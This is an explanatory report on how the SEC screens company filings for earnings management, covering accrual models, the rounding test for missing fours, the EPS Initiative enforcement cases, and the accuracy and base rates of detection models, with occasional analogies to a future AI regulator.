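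predicted accruals = a × (1 / assets) + b × (revenue growth − growth in unpaid customer bills) / assets + c × plant / assets

"Assets" means total assets at the end of the previous year. Dividing by assets puts large and small companies on the same scale, and the model also expresses accruals as a share of assets. The revenue term allows for growth. "Plant" is the original cost of buildings, machinery and other equipment. This term allows for depreciation, so c is normally negative. A regression finds the values of a, b and c that bring the predictions closest to the actual accruals in a comparison group.

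Take a company with assets of 1,000. Its revenue grows by 100, but customers haven't yet paid 40 of that, and its plant cost 400. Suppose that b is 0.1, c is −0.05 and the first term is zero:

- Revenue: 0.1 × (100 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.6%
- Plant: −0.05 × 400 / 1,000 = −2.0%
- Predicted accruals: 0.6% − 2.0% = −1.4% of assets

If the company's actual accruals are 5% of assets and the model predicts −1.4%, the unexplained part is 5% − (−1.4%) = 6.4% of assets, or 64 of profit with no matching cash and no obvious business reason. Researchers call this part discretionary accruals, on the theory that it reflects managers' choices.

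Jones's original model doesn't subtract the 40 in unpaid bills, so it would predict accruals of −1.0% and leave 6.0% unexplained. Premature and invented sales usually show up as unpaid bills, so the original model treats part of the manipulation as normal. The modified version avoids this, but it treats all growth in credit sales as a little suspicious, even when the sales are genuine.

Whether 6.4% is a lot depends on the other companies. If most of them are within 3 points of zero, this company is near the top of the list, but if gaps of 8 points are common, it is unremarkable. The spread is often wide. When known amounts of manipulation were added to real companies' accounts, tests using this model and four similar ones usually missed anything smaller than 10% of assets.

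The comparison group also affects which companies look unusual. Early researchers estimated the coefficients from each company's own history, while most now compare companies with each other. A company that has inflated its profits for years will look normal against its own history. If a whole industry books sales too early, none of its members will stand out from their peers.

Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, also explain that unexplained accruals tend to be higher where reported profits are higher, even if nobody has manipulated anything. A company about to go public may have large unexplained accruals because it has manipulated its accounts, or simply because its business is doing well. Researchers often add profitability or cash flow to the regression to allow for this. Fiechter and Wallmeier find that the best version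 of the regression depends on how the researcher chose the suspected companies, and that the wrong version can give biased results.

### The Accounting Quality Model

Craig Lewis, then the SEC's chief economist, described in *Risk Modeling at the SEC* (2012) how the agency planned to build on this research. His division was designing the Accounting Quality Model, which uses filings from all the companies that report to the SEC to estimate each one's total accruals. The model then separates the part that ordinary business conditions explain from the discretionary part. Staff can use the results to rank companies and identify those that stand out from others in their industry.

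The Jones model treats discretionary accruals as the part of total accruals that its regression does not explain. Lewis's team added variables associated with earnings management to the regression and sorted them into two groups.

Risk indicators are directly associated with earnings management. One example is when a company chooses accounting policies that make the profit it reports to shareholders relatively high, and tax treatments that keep its taxable income low. Another is heavy use of off-balance-sheet transactions, which a company structures so that they don't appear among its assets and debts. Lewis noted that the vast majority of companies use these legitimately, but that they featured in many of the largest accounting scandals. Changing auditors or publishing results late can also be an indicator, because either may point to a dispute with the auditor.

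Risk inducers, such as losing market share or earning less than competitors, give managers a reason to manage earnings. If managers think the trouble is temporary, they may be tempted to inflate this year's profit at the expense of next year's.

Suppose two companies each have unexplained accruals of 6.4%, but only one has just changed auditors, published its results late and lost customers to a rival. The Jones model gives both the same result. Lewis's model would presumably rank the company with these other signs higher, though he didn't publish the equation or the weights.

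Lewis firmly rejected the idea that his team had built a model that could detect fraud, and described the model as one more tool for staff. "Earnings management" includes aggressive choices that accounting rules allow as well as fraud, so a model that finds earnings management hasn't necessarily found fraud. Lewis also acknowledged that academics doubted whether standard models could reliably find earnings management.

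He was worried about false positives, accurate filings that the screening flags as suspect, because they waste investigators' time and cause trouble for the company. Arnold's *Automated Detection in SEC Enforcement* gives an example from the point of view of an economic consultant. A company that attracts customers by giving them longer to pay will report profits well before it receives the cash, even if it is confident that they will all pay. Arnold therefore expected the SEC to rely on combinations of signs. Fast revenue growth is more suspicious if it follows years of stagnation, comes while the rest of the industry is slowing, and brings in no extra cash.

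Researchers commonly test models of this kind by checking whether they would have picked out the companies that the SEC later took action against. Lewis's team did this too, and adjusted the model using feedback from SEC staff. Past cases include only the misreporting that somebody found, so a model that does well on this test may still miss new kinds of misreporting.

### From RoboCop to a dashboard

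The press nicknamed the model "RoboCop", which overstated how developed it was. In June 2014, a month after Lewis left the SEC, the agency's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, admitted that the model was still a prototype, according to Perkins Coie's *Danger, Will Robinson?* (2014). By May 2016 the model had grown into a broader program called Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA), which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) described as the newest development in the SEC's early detection work.

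Scott Bauguess, then the SEC's deputy chief economist, said in an October 2016 speech, *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, that CIRA gave staff a dashboard with more than 230 measures of each company. These included the earlier model's accrual estimates, important financial ratios, and measures of tax treatment, auditor activity and how suspiciously smooth a company's profits were from year to year.

A dashboard makes it easier to see why a company stands out, but with 230 measures, ordinary companies can stand out too. If each measure flagged the most extreme 1% of companies and the measures were unrelated, about 90% of companies would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 0.90). The real measures overlap, which lowers that share, but staff still have to judge which combinations matter.

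By then the SEC was also using software to analyze the text of filings. Its first attempt, soon after the 2008 financial crisis, was a simple word count. In *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*, Bauguess (2017) recalled that staff had searched old filings for mentions of credit default swaps, the insurance-like contracts that contributed to the crisis, to see whether they could have spotted the danger earlier. Three banks first mentioned the contracts in annual reports in 1998, and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004. But the big jump came in 2009, when the crisis was well under way, and an earlier jump would have helped only if staff had already known which words to count.

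Later methods don't need a list of words. Topic modelling sorts the vocabulary of thousands of documents into groups of words that tend to appear together, then measures how much of each document falls into each group. SEC researchers found that companies facing enforcement action over their financial reporting devoted less of their filings to a performance topic. Other software measures how negative the wording is. Staff can then train a second program on past examinations and enforcement cases to score new filings by the patterns associated with problems in those cases.

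Bauguess pointed out that detecting fraud is harder than predicting what shoppers will buy. A retailer has a complete record of purchases, but nobody has a complete record of frauds because some haven't been discovered. An AI regulator would be worse off than the SEC. Text analysis would suit safety reports better than an accrual model would, but there are hardly any past cases to train it on.

### The missing fours

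A different screen looks for much smaller adjustments. Investors pay close attention to earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares) and compare it with analysts' forecasts. Companies normally report earnings per share to the nearest cent.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and a profit of $12.44 million. That is 12.44 cents a share, which rounds to 12. Another $60,000 of profit would make it 12.50 cents, which rounds to 13. This would raise profit by less than half a percent but reported earnings per share by 8%. If the company had started at 12.14 cents, it would have needed another $360,000 to report 13.

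A 4 in the first digit after the cent therefore needs the smallest increase to round up. If companies never made such adjustments, 4 would appear in that place about one time in ten, like any other digit. Grundfest and Malenko (2009), in *Quadrophobia*, found that it appears less often. They examined filings from 22,460 companies between 1980 and 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. A later version of the study covered 951,612 quarterly reports (Woodruff Sawyer's *The SEC, Your CFO, and Quadrophobia*). In the sample described in Validea's *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings*, 4s made up 8.7% of the digits, about one-eighth fewer than expected.

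The best evidence that companies do this on purpose comes from those that lose money. A company with a loss of 12.5 cents a share would like to get it down to 12.4, so that it rounds to 12. Among losses, 4 should therefore be unusually common as the tenths-of-a-cent digit. The *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* puts it at 10.3%, with every digit from 5 to 9 below 10%. A quirk of arithmetic would be unlikely to produce too few 4s among profits and too many among losses.

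The appendix also tests how companies increase their reported earnings. Missing 4s are associated with higher short-term accruals, such as unpaid customer bills, but not with signs of real changes to the business, such as cuts in research spending. This makes sense because in the short time between calculating the first figure and announcing the result, managers can still revise an estimate, but it is too late to sell more goods.

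Grundfest and Malenko acknowledged that proper accounting can produce the pattern, but argued that it is still a sign of a company that takes other liberties. *Quadrophobia* (2022), the published version, which they wrote with Yao Shen, reports that a history of missing 4s predicts later corrections to the accounts, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits.

One version of the score flags a company if it had no 4 in its last four profitable quarters. An entirely honest company has a 66% chance of that (0.9^4), so the score can separate large groups of companies on average but is a weak signal for any single company.

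Longer runs without a 4 are stronger evidence. According to AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number*, Dell didn't report a single 4 from its stock market debut in 1988 until 2006. The probability of that happening by chance over roughly 70 quarters is about 1 in 1,600. Dell later corrected several years of accounts and settled SEC charges that it had used hidden reserves to meet its targets. But a search of thousands of companies with records that long should turn up a few innocent ones with the same run.

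In 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had asked at least ten companies about adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share. The newspaper's sources said that SEC economists had repeated parts of the study and found similar results. These inquiries became known as the Earnings Per Share (EPS) Initiative, which is run by the enforcement division and led to its first settlements in September 2020. The SEC said that the initiative used "risk-based data analytics". It is not clear whether the study inspired the initiative, or how much the initiative relies on the missing 4s. AlixPartners noticed that the first two companies to settle had both met or slightly beaten analysts' forecasts for several quarters in a row before a sharp drop, and suggested that the SEC's software probably looks for this pattern too.

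Analysts can run the rounding test only if the data are precise enough. A company reports earnings per share in whole cents, such as "13 cents", so analysts have to calculate the tenths of a cent by dividing profit by the number of shares. With 100 million shares, a tenth of a cent per share equals $100,000 of profit. A profit figure rounded to the nearest thousand dollars is therefore precise enough, but one rounded to the nearest million is not.

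The accrual model and the rounding test mostly catch different kinds of manipulation. For a company with $200 million in assets, a $60,000 adjustment is 0.03% of assets, too small for any accrual model to detect. The rounding test will probably miss a company that invents $20 million of sales, because that company doesn't need a small adjustment to round its earnings up.

### From a flag to an investigation

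A person has to take over once the software has flagged a company. In a June 2026 report to Congress, SEC staff describe three tools they have built for examining tagged filings:

| Tool | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| Filer Profile | See a company's main financial and audit data in one place, with potentially high-risk items highlighted and links to the sources |
| Financial Statement Query Viewer | Compare figures and notes across companies and years, and track how a company has changed the wording of a note |
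| iView | Open a tagged filing, sort its figures by scale, chart them over time and compare them with benchmarks |

Suppose a reviewer is looking at the company with unexplained accruals of 6.4%. A sensible first step is to use iView to rule out a tagging mistake, because one figure in thousands instead of millions could produce the whole anomaly. Filer Profile may show that the company has recently changed auditors. In the Query Viewer, the reviewer can compare the company's unpaid customer bills with those of competitors and check whether the note about credit terms has changed since last year. If the note explains that customers now have 90 days to pay instead of 30, the reviewer may well end the inquiry.

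If nothing in the filing explains the gap, the reviewer can send a comment letter with the staff's questions, concerns and suggestions. Before sending one, staff consider whether the missing information would be material to understanding the company and to a decision to invest in it, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. Most letters are about more routine matters. In the financial years 2023 and 2024, letters about annual reports most often covered management's commentary on the results, profit measures that depart from the standard accounting rules, and the ownership of companies based in China.

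An unconvincing reply can lead staff to refer the company to the enforcement division. Investigators can also look up a company in the screening results after receiving a tip, such as a report that it is booking sales early. Bauguess said in 2016 that this can corroborate a tip at once. A tip and an anomaly together are stronger evidence than either alone, because unexplained accruals have many innocent causes and employees can be angry for reasons other than misconduct, but both are less likely to point to the same company by accident.

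To bring a securities fraud case in federal court, the SEC has to identify a deception and show that it was material, that it was connected to the purchase or sale of securities, and that the person responsible acted with intent or knowledge. Accrual figures cannot prove what that person knew or intended. Bauguess said in his 2017 speech that a model's prediction cannot and should not be the only basis for an enforcement action, and that investigators still need evidence such as documents or testimony.

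### What is public about the models today

The June 2026 report describes the viewing tools, but its main text doesn't mention the Accounting Quality Model, CIRA or the EPS Initiative. The SEC may still use them. It keeps most of its criteria for choosing companies confidential to protect the review process, partly because companies could otherwise adjust their figures to avoid a flag. Lewis and Bauguess gave their speeches between 2012 and 2017, and the models may have changed a great deal since.

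The criteria in the law itself are public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tells the SEC to consider six things when it schedules reviews beyond the minimum:

- whether the company has made material corrections to its past results
- whether its share price is much more volatile than others
- whether it is among the largest companies by market value
- whether it is an emerging company with an unusual ratio of share price to earnings
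- whether its operations significantly affect an important part of the economy
- anything else the SEC considers relevant

An accrual model or a rounding test would come under the last item. In August 2025, however, the SEC Office of Inspector General found that staff had little guidance on using any of these factors except company size. The guidance had been in draft since May 2017 and didn't define, for example, how much volatility was "significant". SEC managers told the auditors that the heads of the review offices had long experience of judging risk, but accepted the recommendations, which included finishing the guidance.

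The auditors also encouraged the SEC to keep looking for parts of the review process to automate, so people were probably still doing much of the work by hand in 2025.

Only one of the nine offices that review companies by industry consistently recorded why it had chosen a company for an extra review. The other eight did so occasionally or not at all. Without those records, it is hard to judge whether the screening helps, because nobody can check whether reviews prompted by a model's flag found more problems than reviews an experienced accountant chose by instinct. A new AI office could avoid this by adding one field to its records for the reason it opened each review.

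## How much misreporting has the screening caught?

The SEC has publicly credited its data screening with charges against six companies for earnings management, all brought between September 2020 and February 2023. It hasn't published how many companies the software flagged, so outsiders can't calculate how often a flag was right.

The SEC acknowledged that RoboCop was still a prototype in June 2014, and the first earnings cases didn't come until six years later. The SEC credited those cases to the EPS Initiative. An older attempt to choose targets from data also had problems. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb called the results of such initiatives mixed and cited the SEC's case against Yorkville, a hedge fund manager, as an example.

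### Six companies

The SEC (2020) announced the first two cases together. Its June 2024 report to Congress lists all six.

| Company | Charges | What it did, according to the SEC | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (carpet tiles) | September 2020 | Cut expenses without support in five quarters | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial (banking) | September 2020 | Held back $1.3 million of profit, then released it two quarters late | $1.5 million |
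| Healthcare Services Group (cleaning and meals) | August 2021 | Left out losses from lawsuits it was settling | $6 million |
| Rollins (pest control) | April 2022 | Reduced its reserves without support | $8 million |
| Surgalign (surgical implants) | August 2022 | Shipped future orders early to bring revenue forward, without telling investors | $2 million |
| Gentex (car mirrors) | February 2023 | Reduced the amount it had set aside for bonuses | $4 million |

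All six companies settled. Some executives paid too, but much less. Interface's finance chief paid $70,000 and its controller, who ran the accounts, paid $45,000. At Healthcare Services Group, the finance chief paid $50,000 and the controller paid $10,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Healthcare Services Group to Pay $6M Civil Penalty, SEC Says* (2021).

Interface's third quarter of 2015 is the clearest example of how a company adjusts its accounts to meet analysts' forecasts. Analysts expected earnings of 31 cents a share. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), the first draft of the accounts was two cents short. The controller told his staff to find "a pick up of about 740k", and the same day they cut the expense for a stock grant by $628,000, which added almost a cent to earnings per share. They also added only $100,000 to the money set aside for bonuses, instead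 of the roughly $1.67 million required by the company's own forecasts.

The result was still just short. The controller and the finance chief then cancelled $225,000 that the company had set aside for a consultant's bonus. This added 0.2 cents, just enough to round the result up to 31 cents. With proper accounting, Interface would have reported 27 cents.

An accrual model would almost certainly have missed Interface's misstatement. Standard accrual tests usually miss anything below 10% of assets, and the $3.12 million overstatement would reach that threshold only at a company with assets of $31 million or less. The overstatement was 12% of pre-tax income, so Interface earned about $26 million before tax that quarter, and its assets were almost certainly much larger than $31 million.

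The SEC built its case from internal instructions and bookkeeping entries, which don't appear in any filing. Even those records needed checking, because Interface employees supplied documents during the investigation that made it look as though the entries had been supported when they were made. Some of those documents had been changed after the investigation began. Interface told the SEC when it found out.

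Fulton did the opposite of Interface and saved profit for later. It owned the rights to collect payments on mortgages it had sold, and by September 2016 it had deducted $3 million from its earnings because those rights had lost value. Interest rates then rose and the value recovered. Under the method Fulton described in its filings, it should have added back all $3 million at the end of 2016, but it added back only $1.7 million.

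The SEC's *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020) describes how Fulton justified this. An outside expert's valuation supported adding back everything, so a Fulton manager asked whether the expert could revisit some assumptions to lower the value. The expert sent a lower valuation a couple of hours later. Fulton told neither its auditor nor its audit committee about the first valuation. It added back the remaining $1.3 million in the second quarter of 2017, when it would otherwise have missed analysts' forecasts by a cent.

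Fulton's annual report said that an outside expert valued the rights and that management only tested whether the expert's inputs were reasonable. An AI developer's model report could mislead in the same way if it described independent testing but omitted that the developer had asked the tester for a different result.

Healthcare Services Group faced a series of lawsuits from employees over wages. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss as soon as it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. By early 2014 the company had agreed to pay $2.5 million to $3 million to settle three of the cases, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Healthcare Services Group, Inc* (2021). It did not record the loss, which would have lowered its earnings by a cent a share, and reported 21 cents a share, exactly what analysts expected.

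The company recorded $2.5 million two quarters later, when it was already reporting a large loss for other reasons and a slightly larger one was unlikely to be noticed. In 2015 it agreed to pay up to $8 million in another case, left that out as well, and announced record earnings of 23 cents a share when the correct figure was 17 cents.

In the Gentex case, TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Enforcement* (2023) emphasized weak internal controls and missing documents, which had left room to manipulate the bonus figures. Most of the six cases are similar and involve estimates that managers adjusted near the end of a quarter, often by amounts worth only a cent or two a share. None involves invented customers or approaches the scale of Enron. The SEC could bring the Interface case under provisions that a company can violate through negligence, so it didn't have to prove intent to deceive investors.

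The initiative is also a small part of the SEC's accounting enforcement. Only one of the 83 accounting and auditing cases the SEC started in financial year 2023 came from the EPS Initiative, according to Cornerstone Research's *Spike in Fourth Quarter SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. Cornerstone counts that case as the initiative's fifth, but it is the sixth on the SEC's list.

### What the SEC tells Congress

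The SEC has to tell Congress twice a year which enforcement actions resulted from machine-readable data. Its 2023 report said that such data had let staff review thousands of companies for signs of earnings management, and that this had led to charges against six of them (TheCorporateCounsel.net, *XBRL*, 2023). The June 2024 report repeated the claim and named the companies.

The SEC's June 2026 report mentions none of the six. It lists an August 2023 action against the Colombian group Grupo Aval and a subsidiary, and four October 2024 actions against Avaya, Check Point, Mimecast and Unisys over what they had told investors about cybersecurity.

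The report may omit the earlier cases because it covers a limited period, so the omission doesn't mean that the SEC has changed its mind about them. If the report goes back three years, it would include Grupo Aval and leave out Gentex, which settled six months earlier. But if that is the explanation, the EPS Initiative has produced no case since early 2023 that the SEC chose to list.

### Did the cases need tagged data?

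Both reports say the violations would have been significantly harder to find and pursue cheaply or quickly without machine-readable data. This modest claim is better supported in some cases than in others.

The evidence for screening is weakest in Grupo Aval, which was mainly a bribery case. According to the SEC's 2024 report, staff used the data in background research to see more quickly how the financial statements had changed between periods. Someone could have made the same comparison by hand from two annual reports. The 2026 report doesn't explain how the data helped in the cybersecurity cases. Those companies described the effects of the SolarWinds hack in filings made before the SEC required tags on cybersecurity disclosures, so the tags can't have pointed directly to the misleading passages.

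The earnings cases are a better test, because the SEC says the screening started them. But the rounding signal can be found without tagged data. In *Quadrophobia*, Grundfest and Malenko recalculated earnings per share from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, using data that ended in 2006, three years before the SEC required XBRL. A screen for companies that repeatedly just meet analysts' forecasts also needs a source besides company filings, because the filings don't include those forecasts.

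In at least one case, outsiders raised the problem before the SEC contacted the company. An article on the investment site Seeking Alpha accused Healthcare Services Group of "strategic rounding" in March 2017, according to Robbins LLP's *Shareholder Investigation of Healthcare Services*. The SEC first wrote to the company that November. The company had also submitted its first settlement to a court for approval in early 2014, so anyone who compared the court file with the accounts could have asked why the $2.5 million loss was missing.

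Tagged data did reduce the expense of screening. Staff can calculate the tenths of a cent for every listed company as soon as the filings arrive, without buying a database or typing in figures, and then go straight to the notes on bonuses or legal costs. That makes it practical to check thousands of companies that no journalist or short seller is watching. There were other ways to find these cases, and the tagged data didn't include the emails, but it probably made the cases cheaper to find.

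### Twelve quarters out of nineteen

The consultancy StoneTurn reported in *SEC Continues Enforcement Under Its EPS Initiative* that Healthcare Services Group had rounded its earnings up in 12 of its 19 most recent quarters, and suggested that this may have caught the SEC's attention.

An honest company rounds up about half the time, because the digit after the cent is 5 or more about half the time. Its chance of rounding up in at least 12 of 19 quarters is therefore about 18%, the same as the chance of getting at least 12 heads in 19 coin tosses. If 5,500 listed companies were all honest, about 990 of them would have a record at least this lopsided.

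If StoneTurn counted the 19 quarters back from the settlement in August 2021, they began in late 2016, after the misstatements the SEC described. All but about four would have come after the SEC's first letter, so those later quarters can't have prompted it.

Audit Analytics' *What Caused SEC Investigation for Healthcare Services Group, Inc.?* looked at 12 quarters from 2015 to 2018, which better match the period when the SEC became interested. The company rounded up in nine of them. An honest company has a 7% chance of rounding up at least that often, which would still put about 400 honest companies on the list. The digit 4 appeared once, close to the 1.2 times expected for an honest company over 12 quarters, so the record looks normal by the missing-fours test.

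Even so, the SEC was clearly interested in rounding, since it asked about the company's rounding practices in its letter. One source told reporters that the *Quadrophobia* paper was "widely read within the SEC", according to Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings*. Most likely, staff combined rounding with something else. Healthcare Services Group also fitted the pattern that AlixPartners had noticed in the first two cases. Its earnings were close to analysts' forecasts for four quarters in a row, then missed the next forecast by 100%, according to Bradley's *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings* (2021). The theory is that a company can borrow from future profits for only so long before it has to report the shortfall.

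Combining signals greatly reduces the number of honest companies flagged. Suppose 5% of honest companies have such a streak and drop by chance, independently of rounding. Then only 0.9% of honest companies (18% × 5%) would show both signals, or about 50 out of 5,500, few enough for a small team to read their filings. Staff could narrow the list further with information about motive. The published version of *Quadrophobia* finds that missing 4s are more common when executives' pay depends more on the share price, and when a company expects to break the conditions of a loan.

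The SEC could also flag only companies with a more extreme rounding record. A threshold of 16 quarters out of 19 would catch only about 12 honest companies by chance, but it would also have missed Healthcare Services Group.

### How well do published models predict misstatements?

The SEC doesn't publish accuracy figures for its own models, but academics do for theirs. The usual benchmark is the F-score, from *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* by Dechow, Ge, Larson and Sloan (2011). They collected 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. Their main model combines accruals, the share of assets whose value is easiest to adjust, whether the company has recently raised money from investors, and changes in customers' unpaid bills, inventory, cash sales and profitability.

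An F-score of 1 means that a company is as likely to be misstating its accounts as one picked at random, and a score of 2 means that it is twice as likely. With a cut-off of 1, the model flagged about 69% of the misstated years, but it also flagged about 36% of the others, so it does not reliably detect fraud.

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, Bao, Ke, Li, Yu and Zhang (2020) gave a large set of decision trees 28 raw numbers from each company's accounts, rather than ratios chosen by accountants. They trained the model on earlier years and tested it on 2003 to 2008.

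They measured accuracy as how often the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen fraudulent set of accounts than to a randomly chosen, apparently honest one. Guessing would get 50%. Their model got 72.5%, compared with 67.2% for a model using the ratios from the F-score, which is a modest improvement if it holds up.

The 72.5% figure may not fully hold up. Many frauds last for years, so if a company cheats from 2001 to 2004 and the model trains on the first two years, it may flag the company in 2003 because it recognizes the company, not the fraud. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this, but Stephen Walker (2021) argued in *Econ Journal Watch* that they had treated some of these long frauds inconsistently. The original journal published an erratum in 2022, so the figure is best treated as rough. The dispute was possible only because the researchers had released their data and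 code, and nobody can check the SEC's models this way.

### Thirty-eight true flags and 545 false ones

Even a much better model would flag far more companies wrongly than correctly if misreporting is rare. Suppose that 1% of 5,500 companies are misreporting, and that a screen catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a far lower rate of false alarms than the F-score's. The screen would flag about 39 companies that are misreporting and about 545 that are not.

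| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | 38 | 17 | 55 |
| Accurate | 545 | 4,900 | 5,445 |
| Total | 583 | 4,917 | 5,500 |

Of the 583 flagged companies, 38 are misreporting, or about one in 15. False positives outnumber true ones because 99 companies report accurately for every one that misreports. With the F-score's published error rates, the same population would produce about 38 true flags and 1,960 false ones.

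The screening looks much better suited to deciding which filings the SEC should read first than to accusing companies of misreporting. A reviewer who picks a company at random has a 1% chance of finding misreporting, while one who picks from the flagged list has a 6.5% chance. The SEC has to review every company at least once every three years, so screening mostly changes the order of the reviews and how much attention each company gets.

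Suppose reviewers spend two hours on a first look at each flagged company. Checking all 583 would take about 1,170 hours, or roughly 30 hours for each misreporting company. If the reviewers clear 90% of the accurate companies and keep 80% of the misreporting ones, about 30 misreporting companies and 55 accurate ones would remain. More than a third of the remaining companies would then be worth a serious investigation.

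The screen is worthwhile only if the first look takes little effort and mistakes do little harm. That is roughly true when a reviewer opens a viewer and finds that a flagged company has started giving customers longer to pay. Mistakes can do more harm once the SEC sends a subpoena, because an innocent company may spend heavily on lawyers and see its share price fall. The screen also missed 17 misreporting companies, and staff who trust the software too much may give those companies less attention than they would have without it.

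### The frauds nobody found

All these accuracy figures are less reliable because, as Bauguess pointed out, nobody has a complete record of frauds. Researchers normally count a company as honest if the SEC never took action against it.

This could make a model look worse than it is, because the researchers record a false positive when it flags a company whose fraud never came to light. It could also make a model look much better than it is. The 70% is a share of only the frauds that somebody caught, and the uncaught ones may be harder to spot. If investigators have always looked hardest at companies with high accruals, a model trained on their cases will use high accruals to predict enforcement, and its predictions may reflect the investigators' habits more than fraud.

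Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. They compared former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. When the firm collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, so frauds that had already started were more likely to be discovered.

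Their definition of fraud is broader than misstated accounts, but the ratio shows how much undetected cases could change the screen's measured precision. Suppose the 55 misreporting companies in the table are only the ones that eventually get caught, and another 110 are hidden among the "accurate" 5,445. If the screen is just as good at spotting the hidden ones, it flags 77 of them. Then about 115 of the 583 flags are right, or one in five, which is three times the precision calculated from the caught companies alone.

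But if the hidden frauds look just like honest companies, the screen flags only 11 of them. It then catches about 49 of 165 frauds, or 30% instead of the advertised 70%. The published test results would be the same in both cases.

More data on past enforcement can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because the same frauds would be missing from it. A regulator could find out by taking a small random sample of companies the software hadn't flagged and investigating them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. The SEC's reviews every three years also cover unflagged companies, but reviewers mostly read what the company has filed, and in the Interface and Fulton cases the decisive evidence was in internal messages.

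## Did tagging improve financial reporting, and what did it cost?

The SEC has credited only six earnings cases to screening data from thousands of companies. But tagging could also improve accounts without enforcement, if managers report more carefully because they expect more people to check. Investors might benefit too, even when nobody is cheating, because they can get the figures faster. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on the first few years after 2009, and found modest improvements along with signs of early harm to less sophisticated investors.

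### The order in which companies started

The SEC phased in tagging, starting with the largest companies. Those whose publicly held shares were worth more than $5 billion had to begin in June 2009, those above $700 million a year later, and the rest a year after that. For two years, researchers could compare companies that were tagging with companies that hadn't started. If every company had started at once, researchers couldn't have separated the effect of tagging from the many other changes in 2009.

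Researchers usually estimate the effect of tagging with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the notes to a large company's accounts contain 1,800 numbers before tagging and 1,950 afterwards, an increase of 150. Over the same period, the notes of a smaller company that isn't yet tagging grow from 1,000 numbers to 1,030. Researchers subtract the second increase from the first and attribute the remaining 120 to tagging.

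This assumes that both companies would have added the same number without tagging, but they might not have. If a new accounting rule lengthened everyone's notes by 5%, it would add 90 numbers at the large company and 50 at the small one, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference of 40 to tagging. The recovery from the financial crisis could mislead them in the same way if it affected large companies differently. Matching companies by size helps, but close matches are scarce because the SEC chose the largest companies for the first group.

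Hirshleifer and Ma (2024) warn of another problem in *The Effect of New Information Technologies on Asset Pricing Anomalies*. The standard version of the method can compare companies that start tagging later with companies that are already tagging, which biases the result. Their own comparison group includes only companies that hadn't yet started tagging.

After June 2011, no companies were left to serve as a comparison group. The method therefore mostly measures effects in the first year or two, when tagging errors were common and few investors had suitable software. The benefits may well have grown since then, but these studies can't show whether they did.

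### Which investors gained?

An early study by Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014) suggested that tagging put small investors further behind large ones, the opposite of what the SEC had hoped. Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay for them, and they widen this gap when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. The study found that, around the publication of annual reports, the gap widened for companies that had just started tagging, compared with similar companies that hadn't. Trading also fell, especially small trades.

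The most likely explanation is that large investors could afford to write software for the new data while small ones couldn't, and that other traders knew this. Blankespoor, Miller and White found some signs that the effect was weakening in later years.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, asked whether the gap had at least narrowed among professionals. They used trading records from Abel Noser, a consulting firm that analyzes trading costs for institutions. Its database covers 47 million orders from 982 institutions, or about a tenth of all institutional trading. Each year they classed the quarter of institutions that traded the most by value as large and the rest as small.

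They then measured how much and how quickly each institution traded around a company's annual report. Speed was the percentage of a week's trading that fell in the first three days, counting from the day before the report came out. An institution that traded $7 million of a company's shares that week, $4 million of it in the first three days, would score 57%. After companies started tagging, small institutions increased their trading volume and speed by more than large ones did. The small institutions also got better at picking shares, judged by how prices moved over the next few days.

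This comparison is less vulnerable to the size problem because large and small institutions were trading the same companies. An event that affected only big companies should have changed both groups' trading. To bias the comparison, such an event would have to affect small institutions in particular, and only around annual reports. The researchers found no such shift around earnings announcements, which companies usually make before the tagged report comes out, or among institutions that rarely trade. Leaving out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 didn't change the result.

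The study's main weakness is its small amount of tagged data. Only 13 of the 949 companies in the 2009 sample had filed a tagged annual report, rising to 286 of 843 in 2010. The researchers got similar results when they extended the study to 2012, but by then Abel Noser had stopped identifying institutions, so they had to use broker size as a rough substitute.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A small fund with one analyst who can program might narrow the gap with a big bank that already had such data, while a private investor reading the printed accounts falls further behind both. Bhattacharya and colleagues make no claim about private investors, but they point out that trade size had become a poor guide to who was trading, because institutions were splitting large orders into many small ones. That weakens the finding about small trades but not the one about dealers' prices.

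Hirshleifer and Ma studied share prices instead of traders. Some figures in company accounts have predicted share returns. High accruals, for example, have tended to come before poor returns, perhaps because investors didn't notice how much of the profit had not been received in cash. If tagging makes such figures easier to use, investors should take them into account sooner and the patterns should weaken. Patterns based on share prices alone should stay the same, since share prices were already easy to look up.

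One study matched 252 companies that started tagging early with 252 of similar size that started later, and scored each company on five accounting signals. The extra return associated with one more point on the score fell by 0.45 percentage points a month at the early taggers relative to the later ones. Three signals that don't depend on the accounts showed no significant change.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Before tagging, an extra point was associated with only about 0.25% in additional monthly return on average, so a fall of 0.45 percentage points would have reversed the pattern. The data cover just three years, and monthly share returns are very noisy. Only two of the five signals weakened significantly on their own, and accruals wasn't one of them.

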